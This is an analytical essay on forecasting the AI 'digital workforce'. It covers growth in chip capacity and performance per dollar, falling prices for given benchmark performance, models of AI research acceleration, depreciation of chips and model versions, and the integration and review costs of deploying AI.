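The digital workforce is E × H × W, where E is what companies have spent on the chips now in service, H is the compute each of those dollars bought, and W is the work a unit of compute does. This is Davidson's equation with software quality and the runtime requirement merged into W. If all three terms double in a year, the workforce grows eightfold.

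Chip shipments are a small-scale example of the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the average chip was about 21% more powerful. The total compute shipped therefore roughly doubled (1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2).

### How fast chips accumulate

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. More recently, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that new capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both estimates are based on the compute sold each quarter, so they differ mainly in the period they cover. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT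 and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. The lower figure is therefore the better one for a forecast that starts today. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

When growth in chip sales slows, the total stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose sales over four years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units. In the last year, sales grow 2.5-fold, but the stock grows from 22 to 59.5 units, or 2.7-fold. This helps explain Epoch AI's finding that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate, ignoring the retirement of old chips.

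These figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. They therefore exclude improvements in memory, which explain how the capacity to run agents could grow 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Part of the growth comes from improved performance per dollar. Sales data from Epoch AI imply that in the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. H100s had accounted for most of the spending two years earlier, so performance per dollar grew roughly 1.5-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a lower figure of 1.3-fold a year for the largest AI computing clusters. The number of chips in a leading cluster and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold, while hardware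 costs grew 1.9-fold.

Chips also vary widely around the average. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought almost six times as much performance as one spent on H100s. Some of that advantage probably comes from Google designing its own chips, while other companies pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, H would rise without any improvement in technology.

If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, which can't continue indefinitely. According to the same sales data, spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.2% of world output at an annual rate. At 1.7-fold a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in about seven and a half years, not counting buildings and power. AI-related investment already contributed about one percentage point to US economic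 growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate cited by Epoch AI.

One company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about a quarter of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of the world's compute within about three years. A forecast for one company therefore has to assume that its growth slows as its share rises.

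### The falling price of a given level of performance

Nobody measures work per unit of compute directly, so modellers usually infer it from prices. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this exponential rate of decline is six times that of the price of compute, which implies that the price of compute fell about 1.5-fold a year.

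Prices can fall much faster in individual examples. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one from Epoch AI's research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004. The price fell about 80-fold a year, so this example is a poor guide to the average.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated this price by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark, and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

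Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per question if it uses more tokens. Earlier work by Epoch AI compared prices per token and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting tokens, using more models and leaving out the market's first months.

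Their average also combines very different rates. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Modellers should therefore be wary of applying one rate to every task, especially to easy work that AI has been able to do for years. For software engineering, which is closest to the work of many agents, the data included only 21 prices and were compatible with no progress.

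*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much slower decline in prices, using data on more than 3,000 models. Posted prices for the same model fell about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's estimate is probably lower than the others partly because the studies track different models. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, the decline they measured was almost half as large. Prices fall faster for a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model than for the market as a whole.

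Zhu also found that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

### Why the best models don't get cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even as the price of reaching a given score fell. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, cost thousands of dollars. Zhu likewise found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

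The two trends can both hold because customers switch to better models over time. Suppose that last year's best model solved half of a set of problems at $1 each. This year a smaller model solves the same half at $0.15 each. The new best model solves 80%, but it is larger and reasons for longer, so it costs $1.20 per problem. The price of last year's performance has fallen by 85%, while the price of using the best model has risen by 20%.

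For what it spent last year, a company could now run nearly seven times as many digital workers of last year's quality, or slightly fewer workers than last year at this year's quality. A forecast of the number of digital workers is therefore clear only if it holds quality fixed. For work that only the newest models can do, the fast price decline starts only once a model can do the work, often from a high price.

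### A worked example, and how to avoid double counting

The price of an AI's work has three parts:

price of a task = compute per task × cost of compute × markup

Only a fall in the first part raises W. Cheaper hardware lowers the second part, but H already includes that effect. A lower markup saves customers money but doesn't increase the work a chip does.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms on the price of running models. They looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

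Applied to a workforce of 10 million, the current figures give:

| Growth factor | Increase in one year | Digital workers after including it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.67 times | 16.7 million |
| Performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 25 million |
| Work per unit of compute | 3 times | 75 million |

The interval for GPQA Diamond alone would give a result between about 39 and 169 million. The example also assumes that the stock of chips grows as fast as new sales and that the share of chips running workers stays constant.

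Multiplying the 2.5-fold growth in capacity by Roodman's 13-fold fall in price would instead give 325 million, but this would count cheaper hardware twice and treat any fall in markups as an increase in work done.

Other overlaps are harder to spot. Tadepalli notes that some of the price decline comes from distillation and from training small models for longer, which both use more training compute to save runtime compute. A modeller who applies both the price decline and a separate training-runtime tradeoff counts those savings twice. Gains from faster memory can probably be double-counted in a similar way. If the hardware adjustment covers only arithmetic per dollar, the threefold software estimate still includes those gains, and combining that estimate with the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would count them twice.

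### Digital researchers on a fixed stock of chips

If the chips stop growing, only W can increase the number of digital workers. Tadepalli models AI research under this condition, with the number of human researchers also fixed. The supply of digital researchers is

X = ν × Z

where Z is the fixed stock of runtime compute and ν is efficiency, the research work that one unit of compute does. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Efficiency therefore has the same role as population growth in older growth models, in which a population of constant size can't keep ideas growing exponentially because each one is harder to find than the last.

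The model has a separate quantity for capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Raising it spreads the existing digital researchers over more tasks without adding to their number. More efficiency adds researchers, but they can't do the tasks that still need people.

The model's formula for research capacity shows why both matter. With Tadepalli's default for how well one task substitutes for another (σ = 0.61, taken from *GATE*), AI would multiply the research capacity of the human team by:

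| Digital researchers per human | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |

When AI can do half the tasks, having ten times as many digital researchers raises capacity by less than 30%, because the half that people must still do limits progress. With only ten digital researchers per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because there are too few digital researchers to cover the extra tasks and people would have to do some of the work AI could do.

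Acceleration requires two conditions. The first concerns efficiency:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input > 1

When this ratio is above one, doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the number of digital researchers, which is enough to carry out the next doubling. When it is below one, each round of progress provides less research than the next round requires.

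The second condition has the same form, but concerns the limit that human-only tasks place on research. With unlimited digital researchers, capacity could rise only to

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Capability returns compare growth in this limit with growth in research input, and they must also exceed one. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other.

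To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli gives half the weight to the GPQA Diamond result from Gundlach and colleagues, which is 1.17 log points a year. Three estimates based on training share the other half. Two of them are similar, at 0.99 and 0.92, but the third is only 0.09, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86 log points a year, so

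efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% interval for the returns to research runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed for sustained acceleration in the model. Lowering the returns by about 6% would rule out that acceleration.

Estimated capability returns are higher, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The estimate then uses METR's timed tasks to gauge how much work consists of longer tasks, which suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, all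 longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would cut capability returns to about 1.4, which still passes the test.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Research accelerated in 49% of the simulations:

| Conditions that held | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations.

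Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether research accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Research accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Reasonable changes to the calculation's inputs can put efficiency returns above or below one. Using only the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues would raise them to 1.36. The main model leaves out experiments, and counting experiment compute as a research input would raise the growth of research inputs to about 1.15 log points and lower the returns to 0.80.

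Roodman's 13-fold price decline would raise the returns to about 3, but it includes cheaper hardware and lower markups, which wouldn't help on a fixed stock of chips. Taking out hardware alone would still leave returns above 2.5. Roodman's data are also more recent, so efficiency may be improving faster than Tadepalli assumes. We can't tell how much faster from the price data alone, because they don't separate out the effects of markups and extra training.

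Another weakness of the model is that Tadepalli measures staff growth and efficiency growth over different periods. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, which may understate its effect. The model also assumes that some tasks always need people, so it can't describe fully automated research.

### When demand outgrows capacity

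The world's stock of chips is growing, but demand for their work may be growing faster. In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year at Google and, by one outside estimate, across all providers.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens people might want at current prices. It started from the heaviest users. Some software engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, while Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily did so as intensively, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. At these growth rates, demand would overtake the capacity of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after roughly:

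| Input per request | Capacity at the end of 2025 (output tokens per second) | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The dates are rough because Blackwell chips supplied only about 40% of the world's AI compute, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use are. Growth in token use is also partly due to falling prices, so it might slow if prices stopped falling. Still, capacity for agents with long contexts is likely to run short first, and these agents most resemble digital workers.

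A shortage of compute would raise the price of a digital worker without changing how many a given chip can run. If demand grows tenfold in a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, buyers would want 2.9 times the available compute at the old price. If each 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1%, the price of compute would have to rise 2.9-fold, and a digital worker that cost $5 an hour would cost almost $15. If each 1% rise reduces demand by 2% instead, the worker would cost about $8.60. For work that people can also do, human wages would limit the increase. High prices would encourage companies to build more chips, but Li and Bye point out that supplies of high-bandwidth memory limit how many they can make.

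Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise prices for those who want the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Those users may still get results at least as good as today's. If software triples the work done per unit of compute each year, 3.4-fold annual growth in compute becomes about tenfold growth in capacity at today's quality, which roughly keeps pace with demand. Customers who always want the newest model benefit less, because new models tend to be larger and reason for longer, which uses up the savings.

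Shortages would also make W harder to measure. Scarce compute raises the price of AI work even while software improves, so a modeller who relied on that price alone would underestimate progress in efficiency. To correct for this, the modeller would need to track chip rental prices as well as the price of the work.

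## Wear and obsolescence of chips and models

Chips break down and lose value when better ones go on sale, and their owners write them off on a fixed schedule. All three are called depreciation, but only breakdowns and deliberate retirement reduce the number of digital workers a fleet of chips can run. Lost value raises the yearly cost of owning a chip, while the accounting schedule affects a company's reported profit but not the chips themselves. Trained models don't wear out, but they can lose most of their commercial value within months.

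### Which kind of depreciation goes where

A model of takeoff usually tracks the stock of compute with an equation like this:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − δ) + new chips

Here δ is the share of compute that leaves service during the year. A five-year-old chip that still runs at its original speed can run as many copies of a given model as it could when new, even if its resale price has fallen by 90%. A modeller who set δ to the fall in resale prices would therefore undercount the copies that existing chips can run.

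Falling prices do belong in the yearly cost, because someone who buys a chip today gives up the chance to buy an equivalent one more cheaply next year. Economists call this the user cost, or rental cost, of capital:

**yearly cost = price × (interest rate + physical depreciation + expected yearly price fall)**

If annual interest is 10%, physical depreciation is 15% and the expected price fall is 30%, a $40,000 chip costs 55% of its price per year, which is $22,000, or $2.51 an hour. If the chip is busy 70% of the time, that comes to $3.59 per hour of use. Without the price fall, the chip would cost $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour. These figures exclude electricity, buildings and staff.

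A 30% yearly fall in price is close to what recent data imply. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which means the price of a given amount of performance falls by about a third. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the yearly cost of the $40,000 chip could be anywhere from about $20,600 to $25,900. But the price of a particular chip can fall much more slowly while its maker is still selling it. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 7% a year. A buyer who expected that rate to continue would calculate a cost of $1.46 an hour for the $40,000 chip.

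### Why fast growth hides retirement

Suppose every chip works for exactly five years. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, this year's purchases are 98 times as large as those of five years ago, which are now retiring. The retiring chips are then a tiny part of the fleet. Measured against the fleet at the end of the year, the share that retires is:

| Yearly growth in purchases | Three-year lives | Five-year lives |
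|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 20% |
| 1.5-fold | 14% | 5% |
| 2.5-fold | 4% | 0.6% |

Based on the bottom row alone, a forecast could ignore retirement for a year or two with little error, but retirement matters more once purchases stop growing. With five-year lives, the share of the fleet retiring would be 1% in the first year after growth stopped, 8% in the fourth and 20% in the fifth. From then on, all new purchases would replace old chips and the fleet would stop growing.

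Davidson's model keeps the cumulative stock of AI chips separate from annual production. If chips last five years, one year's purchases make up 61% of the fleet when purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, but only 20% when purchases are flat. In the flat case, using annual production as a stand-in for the fleet would miss four-fifths of the chips.

*GATE* removes 30% of the compute stock each year, regardless of the chips' ages. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, this makes the stock about a quarter smaller than it would be if chips lasted forever. If purchases stayed flat, the stock would settle at about 3.3 years' purchases, compared with five years' purchases if every chip lasted five years.

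### How often chips fail

GATE's 30% rate comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI runs on. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a rate closer to 36% a year. Titan may be a poor guide to newer machines, because some of its original GPUs failed much earlier than expected and the replacements installed in 2017 were more reliable.

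GATE's main text also justifies the 30% by obsolescence. But the model already accounts for obsolescence, because new chips deliver more compute per dollar as hardware improves, and a planner who buys early misses out on them. If part of the 30% represents obsolescence too, GATE counts it twice and removes chips that still work.

Chips newer than Titan's have proved more durable, even when bought second-hand. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2018, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU, so the GPU failure rate was 0.8% a year. The team had stress-tested the chips and discarded the weak ones before starting, so the rate for an unselected batch would be higher.

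Reported failures are much more frequent in large clusters. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, and many of these failures need repair by the vendor. The monthly rates add up to 24–60% a year, but this sum isn't a value for δ because repaired machines return to service. Failures can also waste the time of working chips. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model, dealing with failures reportedly took up 56% of the training time.

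A modeller can account for such interruptions by lowering the share of the fleet available at any moment. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with A40, A100 and H100 chips. Cui projected that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures, or about a quarter of that if GPUs were available 99.9% of the time. A fleet with 10% of its chips in reserve runs about 10% fewer digital workers, but it doesn't lose another 10% every year.

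The 15% in the rental-cost example is a cautious assumption, far above the used V100s' failure rate and about half of GATE's rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) suggests that extreme heat may speed up wear in AI hardware, which is one reason not to apply the V100 result to newer chips that run hotter. At 5% instead of 15%, the $40,000 chip would cost $2.05 an hour.

### Accounting lives and the dispute over them

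Companies usually spread the price of a server evenly over its expected useful life. A $40,000 chip adds $6,667 a year to expenses over six years, $8,000 over five and $13,333 over three. The choice of lifespan changes the profit reported each year but not what the company paid.

According to the National Law Review, many large technology companies lengthened the useful lives they assign to servers between 2020 and 2024, then diverged in 2025. Company filings collected in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) show that Microsoft and Alphabet use six years. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years in 2025, while Amazon shortened the life of part of its fleet to five years, citing the pace of progress in AI.

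In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the large cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. He estimated that this would overstate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach reports that Burry expected AI hardware to become obsolete in two to three years, and that Nvidia responded with a memo to Wall Street analysts. Nvidia argued that its customers' depreciation periods of four to six years reflected how long chips stayed in use, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pointed to five-year customer contracts and to 95% resale values for A100s and H100s.

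Burry and Nvidia could both be partly right. A chip can run for six years and still lose most of its value in three, so evidence that old A100s are busy doesn't show what they are worth. CoreWeave's 95% figure would be more direct evidence against Burry, but it can't be the price of a typical used A100, because Cao and colleagues found the 40-gigabyte version selling for $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below its $12,000 launch price. The figure would make more sense as a comparison of rental rates. Both sides also had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares.

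The dispute affects a count of digital workers only indirectly. If the cloud companies cut the accounting life of their chips from six years to three, yearly depreciation on those chips would double, but no chips would go offline. Lower reported profits could still make it harder to raise money for new chips, which would slow the fleet's growth.

### Rental and resale prices in 2026

Rental prices rose soon after Burry's warning. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for H100s on one-year contracts, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for coding agents and open-weight models surged. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts for four more years at the original rates. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese industry sources who reported a smaller rise over a similar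 period.

The rental-cost formula gives the rent that owners need to break even on new purchases. With the same rates as before, an H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 costs $1.63 an hour before electricity and hosting. October's rent barely covered that, while March's was well above it. Rents can stay above the break-even level for as long as chipmakers can't keep up with demand. To estimate the current cost of a digital worker, a modeller should therefore use market rents where they exist, and keep the formula for longer forecasts.

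By August 2026, median rates for chips rented on demand were $3.38 an hour for the H100, $4.47 for the H200, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300, according to Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the one-year contracts, because customers normally pay more for the freedom to leave.

Tunguz treats the gap between B200 and H200 rents as a sign of how fast older chips lose value. The gap nearly closed in late 2025, then widened to $1.80 an hour by spring 2026. But the gap can widen even while rents for older chips are rising. Those rents rose in the six months to March 2026, which left owners of older chips better off.

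Some old chips kept losing value during the shortage. V100s cost $10,000 each at launch. Cao and colleagues paid $170–215 each for them in mid-2024, and by March 2026 they cost about $60. They lost roughly half their value each year, even as rents for H100s climbed. A V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold most of the models that customers want, so the surge in demand did little to support its price. A used H100 sold for $18,500, about 29% less than the new price in 2025.

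Cao and colleagues also fitted curves to these prices and found that chips lose value faster as they age. If so, a constant rate of 30% a year overstates the loss for new chips and understates it for old ones. The evidence for the early years is thin, though, because the researchers had no resale prices from the first three to four years after each chip's launch.

Used prices are also hard to measure. Hashrate Index found refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s listed from about $7,800 in early 2026, four times the price that Cao and colleagues found on eBay. It notes that private sales can be much cheaper than public listings. Depreciation estimates based on resale prices should therefore use completed sales of the same version of a chip.

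### When an old chip is still worth its electricity

If power and space are plentiful, an owner should keep a chip running as long as its work is worth more than the electricity, maintenance and hosting it requires, regardless of what the owner paid for it. For Cao and colleagues' V100 chips, the electricity cost much less than the work was worth. At US prices, they used about $0.20 of electricity to process a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a commercial provider charged $0.88 for the same amount. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the electricity cost about a seventh of a cent and the provider charged ten cents.

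When power is scarce, the owner also has to consider what a newer chip could do with the same electricity. With the larger model, the electricity that V100s needed to process a million tokens would have been enough for about 40 million on B200s. At $0.88 per million tokens, a data centre running V100s would give up about $35 of revenue to earn $0.88. It should replace them as soon as it can get B200s, even though the V100s still earn more than their electricity costs. With the smaller model, B200s were only about four times as efficient, so the case for replacement is weaker.

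A chip's working life depends on the market as well as on its physical condition. When chips are scarce, owners keep old ones they would otherwise throw away. If there is a glut, or if electricity becomes the main constraint, they retire working chips early. A fixed depreciation rate δ can't represent this, so a forecast with a large swing in the price of compute should let the retirement age vary with that price.

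### Chips of different vintages

Economists faced the problem of adding up old and new machines long before AI. In a 1960 paper, Robert Solow assumed that technical progress improves only newly built machines and leaves existing ones as they are. Each year's machines form a vintage, and the capital stock adds up the surviving vintages, weighted by quality:

effective capital = sum over vintages of (amount invested × quality per dollar × share still working)

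In 1997 Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used a version of this idea that is easier to measure:

next year's capital = (1 − δ) × this year's capital + q × investment

where q is the amount of capital that a unit of investment buys. They estimated q from the falling price of equipment relative to consumer goods, and attributed about 60% of the growth in US output per hour after the Second World War to improvements in new equipment. In their model, δ covers only physical wear. A rise in q lowers the value of an old machine without reducing what it produces, which is the distinction between the stock equation and the rental-cost formula.

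AI differs because better software also improves old chips. GATE models this by applying hardware progress only to new purchases and software progress to the whole stock. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips in each of three years, while compute per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year. The three years' purchases supply 1, 1.5 and 2.25 units of compute, or 4.75 in total. That total stays the same if next year's chips are twice as good. Doubling software efficiency, however, doubles the output of every chip, old or new, so the same fleet does the work of 9.5 units.

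Old chips don't always benefit equally in practice. Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s had nearly the same nominal 16-bit speed as eight B200s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s compared with 1.8 × 10^16), so a stock measured in FLOP/s would count the two sets as nearly equal. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the V100s processed about 45% as many tokens as the B200s would. With the 70-billion-parameter model, which doesn't fit in one V100's memory, they processed only 4% as many, even with software that the team had written specially for them.

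Obsolescence can reduce the work a chip does, as well as its price, if developers move to AI models that run poorly on it. A modeller can account for this by measuring the output of each generation of chip on the AI model in question, and by applying software gains only to the chips that can use them. A chip's age alone is too crude a measure, because a V100 may be nearly useless for one AI model and good value for another.

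### Trained models as capital

A trained model is also a capital good, but its weights don't wear out. Since developers can copy them freely, there is no stock of copies to build up or replace. GATE therefore has no depreciation term for its largest training run, which can only grow, and tasks stay automatable once AI has learned to do them.

A model near the frontier can lose most of its commercial value within a year. Zhang and colleagues followed the weekly sales of several hundred model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from 2024 to 2026. The median version that was near the frontier at its release lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its first month on sale, and 96% within a year. By their main estimate, newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The older versions' prices hardly changed as customers left for better models.

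The decline varied by use. In programming, a frontier version's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks. In role-play, halving took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. This suggests that versions lose value fastest where extra capability matters most. OpenRouter attracts customers who can switch models easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with established systems to switch more slowly.

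A typical frontier version still on sale after a year had lost market share, but the market grew so quickly that the version earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than near its launch. However, OpenRouter's revenue grew unusually fast. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the version's earnings would have fallen by 67–78%.

Zhang and colleagues put the depreciation rate at 3.2 log points a year and apply the rental-cost formula with no physical wear and 10% interest. On these figures, a model version worth $100 million must earn at a rate of about $330 million a year, compared with $55 million for $100 million of chips at the rates used earlier. The 3.2 is entirely due to obsolescence from better models, so adding a separate price fall would count that obsolescence twice. They calculate that a frontier version needs annualised revenue of about three times its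 development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself, assuming a 60% profit margin and revenue growth similar to that of the largest developers.

Developers keep old versions available well after most of this value has gone. They typically announce a version's retirement after 11 months, when it has about a fortieth of its peak share, and switch it off after 16. Until then it can do everything it could do at launch, so a modeller who cut its capability by 96% a year would be wrongly treating its falling sales as a loss of ability. Switching it off doesn't destroy any digital workers, because the chips can run its successor.

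Model development also produces data, methods and infrastructure that a developer can reuse. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses value at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 40–50%, much more slowly than any single version does. They also find that only 14–24% of spending on versions adds to the total value of versions in use, while the rest makes up for obsolescence. This would be true even if every new version could do tasks that no earlier one could.

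## Integration, supervision and reallocation costs

An employer who wants AI to do a task has to pay for more than compute. Someone must connect the model to the company's data and software, redesign the work around it, check the results and deal with the mistakes that get through. If a person has to check every result, that can cost more than the compute, and a shortage of checkers can limit how much work AI does, however many chips there are.

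### One-off costs and costs per task

Some of these costs come mainly at the start. Before a model can settle insurance claims, engineers have to give it access to the claims database, managers have to decide which claims it may settle alone, and adjusters have to write down rules they normally carry in their heads. Compute, review and repairs recur with every claim. A company with many claims can spread the one-off costs thinly, but volume does nothing to lower the recurring ones. (Set-up costs can also come back. Developers typically switch off a model version about 16 months after launch, and a careful company has to test the successor on its own work before relying on it.)

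Computer vision shows how set-up costs can determine whether automation is worthwhile. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks firms could automate for less than they paid people to do them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports their finding that AI could cost-effectively replace only 23% of the wages for such work. Fortune (2024) describes one of their cases, a hypothetical bakery where bakers spend 6% of their duties inspecting ingredients by eye. At an illustrative salary of $50,000 a year, a perfect system would save at most $3,000 per baker annually, too little for a small bakery to cover the cost of cameras and a custom model. A chain with 1,000 bakers could save up to $3 million a year with the same model.

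According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers expected computer vision to take decades to become economical for firms, even if costs fell by 20% a year. They added that vendors selling AI as a service could speed this up by spreading development costs over many customers. General-purpose models have since spread much of that cost. A bakery in 2026 doesn't need to train its own model to recognise bad flour, so the 23% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The bakery still needs cameras and someone to decide what to do when the model flags a delivery.

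Set-up costs also differ between tasks that look alike. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) rates over 420 occupational tasks by how many visual judgements each task needs and how many categories each judgement has to distinguish. One task needs 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while a system for wildlife biologists might need a single judgement that distinguishes 500 species. The paper examines when a firm does better to automate only part of a task, for instance by having a model identify the 50 most common species and leaving the rest to a biologist.

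### The cost of an accepted result

A simple formula combines the one-off and recurring costs:

**cost per accepted result = (compute + review) ÷ success rate + set-up cost ÷ number of accepted results**

Compute and review are the costs of one attempt, and the success rate is the share of attempts that the reviewer accepts. Suppose a task takes a person an hour at a wage of $80. The model uses $5 of compute per attempt, a person at the same wage spends ten minutes reviewing the result ($13.33), and 80% of attempts pass. Leaving set-up aside, an accepted result costs $18.33 ÷ 0.8, or $22.92. Improving one number at a time gives:

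| Change | Cost per accepted result | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22.92 | – |
| Compute at half the price | $19.79 | 14% |
| Free compute | $16.67 | 27% |
| Every attempt succeeds | $18.33 | 20% |
| Five minutes of review instead of ten | $14.58 | 36% |

Halving review time would save more than making compute free. Forecasts will therefore overstate the saving if they equate a fall in compute prices with an equal fall in the cost of AI labour wherever people still check the work.

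Set-up can matter more than any of this. If set-up costs $100,000, it adds $50 to the cost of each result when the company accepts 2,000 results, but only $1 when it accepts 100,000. The company needs about 1,750 accepted results before AI becomes cheaper than paying people $80 per result.

Compute can be the larger cost. The Decoder reports that costs on a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks ranged from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At $31 per attempt, compute would cost more than twice as much as review in the example, and halving the price of compute would cut the total cost by 35%.

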